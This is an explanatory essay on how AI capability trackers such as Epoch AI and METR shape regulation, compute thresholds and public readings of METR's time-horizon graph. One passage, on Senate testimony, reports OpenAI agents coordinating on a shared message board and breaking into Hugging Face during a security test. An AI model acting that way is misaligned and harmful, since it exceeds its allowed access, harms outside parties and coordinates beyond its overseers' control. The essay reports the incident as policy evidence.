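Trackers could have more influence when lawmakers revise the rules. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, with a preference for definitions that people other than the developer can verify. A compute threshold fits that preference poorly because outsiders can rarely verify the compute totals for leading models. In Europe, the Commission can apply its strictest rules to a model below 10^25 FLOP on other grounds, including benchmark results and how autonomously the model can act, so a capability tracker's figures could become evidence in a legal decision.

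Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind explain in an essay why compute thresholds are getting less reliable. When the EU drafted its law, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute, and more pretraining compute fairly consistently produced a better model. Developers now also use compute for reward models, separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning, and the rules don't count that compute. Finished products can also gain abilities from coding tools or web search without extra training.

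According to the essay, a compute threshold can still be useful if lawmakers use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Developers roughly settle how much compute they will use before training starts, auditors can check the total afterwards, and the unit is the same for every company.

### What Anthropic's proposal implies

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal regulation that would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and meet a financial test.

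| Rule | Compute threshold | Additional test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | 10^26 | None for general models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Commission may add models below it | In force |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | In force |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Proposal |

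Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, so it might want a lower threshold. A rule meant for the most capable models would miss many of them if its threshold were 10^26 FLOP.

A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs only about $14 million if the chips run at 40% utilisation and rent for $2 an hour. Many companies can afford that, so the proposal would exclude small developers mainly through its financial test. A compute estimate that was three times too high or too low would rarely change who was covered, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would all qualify easily. The proposal is in effect a rule about companies, one of the alternatives that Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers discuss. Enforcing it would depend more on spending and revenue data than on compute estimates for individual models.

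The weak point is a small but very efficient developer. A company with a research budget of $200 million and little revenue would escape the rules even if it trained a dangerous model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Better training methods make this more likely over time. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 after:

ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

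Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall and says a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. It also wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

Capability thresholds would have their own problems. If a law had covered every model with a time horizon above three hours, GPT-5 would have been exempt under METR's first estimate of about 2.3 hours and covered under its later estimate of 3.6 hours, even though only the test had changed. Such a law would have to specify a version of the test, and lawmakers would have to replace that version once models became too capable for it to measure.

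OpenAI published its proposal for federal rules eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy think tank, objected that OpenAI had specified how federal law would override state law in much more detail than how to measure models or define thresholds. Policymakers would have to fill those gaps, probably with help from trackers.

### Use inside the companies

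Anthropic used an index modelled on Epoch AI's ECI, but not Epoch AI's own scores, in its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. The company needs to know whether its progress is speeding up, and this is easier to see when models from different dates are on one scale. Anthropic's index includes internal benchmarks that outsiders can't run, so they can't recalculate its scores or compare them with Epoch AI's. The index was only one piece of evidence in the assessment, so its use doesn't show that a different score would have changed the decision.

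METR's clearest effect on companies came from a policy idea, not its numbers. In September 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals, it promoted responsible scaling policies, in which a developer commits in advance to stronger safeguards if its models reach certain capabilities. By February 2025, eight companies had published safety policies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's list of updates. METR told the White House in March 2025 that it had advised many of the leading developers on such frameworks. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework of this kind.

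METR doesn't deserve all the credit for these policies. Anthropic published its own policy in the same month as METR's proposal, and governments pressed companies to adopt such policies at a summit in Seoul in 2024. But METR proposed the policies early and helped companies write them, so it probably affected their behaviour. Its measurements may have mattered less than the advice of people who knew what models could do.

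### What governments have used

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by about 30 governments, has used METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's figures on the growth of training compute. This gives officials in many countries the same facts to start from. But the report deliberately makes no policy recommendations, so its citations don't show that the figures influenced any particular decision.

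Epoch AI's paid advice may have had more direct effects, since it may reach the people who write the rules when they need it. Epoch AI lists consultations for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2024/25 and for the EU's AI Office in 2026. It says that work for governments on sensitive topics can't always be published. When advice stays private, outsiders can't tell what Epoch AI told officials or whether they followed it.

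METR's most visible contribution to lawmaking was Senate testimony about one incident. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists METR's president, Chris Painter, as a witness at a subcommittee hearing on 30 September. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he told senators that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have done, and described how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. According to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026), OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Around 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in.

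Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's chairman, used the hearing to promote an upcoming bill that would make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). METR's account gave Hawley evidence for the bill, but he seems to have been planning it already. An incident also suits a debate about liability better than a trend does, because it has an identifiable victim and company.

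The strongest federal intervention of 2026 targeted specific models. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, federal officials in June effectively limited how Anthropic could release its Mythos-class models, without first persuading a court or Congress to do so, and asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6. METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that month, but the timing alone doesn't show that officials relied on it.

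### How people misread METR's graph

METR's time-horizon graph has reached far more people than any other tracker's work. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, describes investors studying the graph for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or fading, and AI companies competing for higher scores. The article suggests it is only a slight exaggeration to say the graph is holding up the world's stock markets.

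The graph's effect on investment is unproven. Purchases of AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, two years before METR published the graph, so companies had other reasons to spend. Investors may also cite the graph to justify investments they already wanted to make. It is more plausible that the graph leads developers to compete for higher scores, since they can choose which skills to train.

In February 2026, MIT Technology Review called METR's time-horizon graph the most misunderstood graph in AI. Readers often mistake it for a measure of how long models can work alone, or of AI's abilities in general. METR evidently thought the criticism was fair, since it called the article "particularly nuanced" in its progress report.

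A month earlier, METR (2026) had published a note in which one of the time-horizon paper's main authors listed similar misreadings. METR had estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

The same note gives examples of how much the horizon depends on the kind of work. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

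A horizon of two hours also doesn't mean that a company can hand over every task shorter than two hours. Take a task that a person does in an hour and an AI completes correctly half the time. If checking the AI's work takes 20 minutes and the person redoes every failure from scratch, the average time needed is:

20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 minutes

The AI has saved only ten minutes, and it would save nothing if checking took half an hour. Some jobs are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. An AI with a longer horizon may fail less often, but each failure may take longer to fix.

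Long-range forecasts magnify small uncertainties in the graph. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model includes a number for how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. According to the METR note, changing that number alone can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. The note still endorses the paper's long-run growth rate and its projection that models would reach month-long tasks in about 2030 if the trend continued.

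### What helps a number travel

A single, memorable figure helps most. Someone who has never heard of a benchmark can understand "AI can do tasks that take people five hours", but an ECI score of 150 needs an explanation. A memorable figure can still rest on little evidence, though. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the leading models during most of 2025. The topics were public, so a developer could have raised its score by training on similar problems, even unintentionally.

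A tracker's impact depends partly on which result it makes the headline. METR also reported that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of its longer tasks, which are more like real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that this could reasonably have been the main result, and that the work would then have had much less impact. The low success rate is consistent with the upward trend, since models can improve quickly and still fail most messy tasks. But readers who saw only the trend got a more impressive picture than readers who saw both.

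Free reuse spreads a tracker's numbers quickly, but the tracker can't control what people do with them. Epoch AI lets anyone republish its data with credit, which helps explain why its figures appear in Stanford's AI Index and on Our World in Data. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project, assumed that METR's trend would continue to speed up. Naam calculates that the task lengths in the scenario are now more than 110 times those that OpenAI and Google report from their own staff's work. METR never made that forecast, but readers who see it fail may well trust METR's measurements less.

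To influence a decision, a number must also be available before people make up their minds. METR included its time-horizon result in advice to the White House in March 2025, before it had published the paper. It told officials that the horizon had grown more than a hundredfold in five years, and that the trend implied month-long tasks within five more. Officials could use the finding early but could not yet check the data behind it. According to the METR note, the team did only as much work as the main result required, because writing tasks and paying people to attempt them were so expensive. That was enough to estimate a growth rate, but many readers used the graph to compare individual models.

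A reputation for neutrality lets people on opposite sides cite the same source. In July 2025, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools while believing the tools had made them about 20% faster. Sceptics welcomed it as proof that the AI boom was mostly hype, as optimists had the time-horizon graph. By early 2026, METR estimated that AI was probably speeding programmers up by about 20%, which would mean that anyone still citing the trial to describe current tools had the direction of the effect wrong.

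METR (2025) considered the headline "Developers Overestimate Speedup" for that trial, because the evidence for this was stronger and the finding more likely to apply elsewhere. It chose to emphasize the slowdown because it judged this to be a real result that deserved to be stated clearly, especially since it was partly in tension with METR's earlier work on the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. METR expected people to share the chart without the paper, so it put as much context as it could into the title and subtitle.

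METR had learned this partly from the time-horizon graph. Many readers thought the graph covered all tasks, when METR meant only software tasks that a program can score, and METR wished its blog post had been clearer. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update includes the warning that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". That won't prevent every misreading, but a caveat is harder to leave out when it is in the title rather than in an appendix.

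### Should trackers recommend policies?

Epoch AI says it doesn't recommend policies, though it will describe what a policy would do. METR does, and in March 2025 it advised the White House to help developers protect their models from theft and to consider requiring outside oversight of safety plans above some scale of training.

METR has a good reason to comment on policy, because people who measure AI systems know which rules would be unworkable and which information is missing. If they keep quiet, companies with a direct interest will advise lawmakers instead, and OpenAI's proposal shows that a developer may leave the details of measurement for others to settle. It would also be strange for a tracker to publish evidence of serious danger and refuse to discuss what to do about it.

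The main drawback of recommending policies is lost trust. Someone who dislikes a tracker's recommendation may start to doubt its numbers, as opponents of climate superfund laws did with Richard Heede's emissions data. A tracker that has publicly backed a policy also has a reason to prefer results that support it. And knowing how to measure AI isn't enough to decide how much economic benefit a country should give up to reduce a risk.

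A tracker may benefit from its own recommendations. METR asked for the government's standards body to lead work on measuring long-horizon autonomy and automated AI research, both of which METR measures. It may be right that these matter most, but such standards would also raise demand for its expertise. There is little sign that the advice had much effect. The White House's July 2025 plan called for more federal testing of models, but more than 10,000 other people and organisations had also submitted comments. The plan did not call for reports of training runs.

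Epoch AI is restrained, but it isn't completely neutral. It has to choose what to study, and a finding that a threshold will cover many developers helps people who want to raise it, while a finding that very capable models fall below it helps those who want to lower it. Its essay with the Google DeepMind writers also ends with options that policymakers "could consider", which is close to a recommendation, and Google is one of the companies that the rules cover. The options don't obviously favour Google, since rules for whole companies would certainly include it, but a reader could reasonably ask who chose them.

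Recommendations about measurement are easier to defend than recommendations about how much risk to accept. A tracker that asks for published compute totals is asking for data it needs to do its job accurately. METR's request for reports of large training runs is a request about measurement, but its support for outside oversight depends more on its view of the danger.

METR generally puts accuracy first, "even when that means giving up opportunities to have more influence", although it thinks work closer to advocacy can have a place. It also publishes enough data that people who disagree with its views can test its findings. Transformer's criticism, for example, relied on METR's own results for messy tasks.
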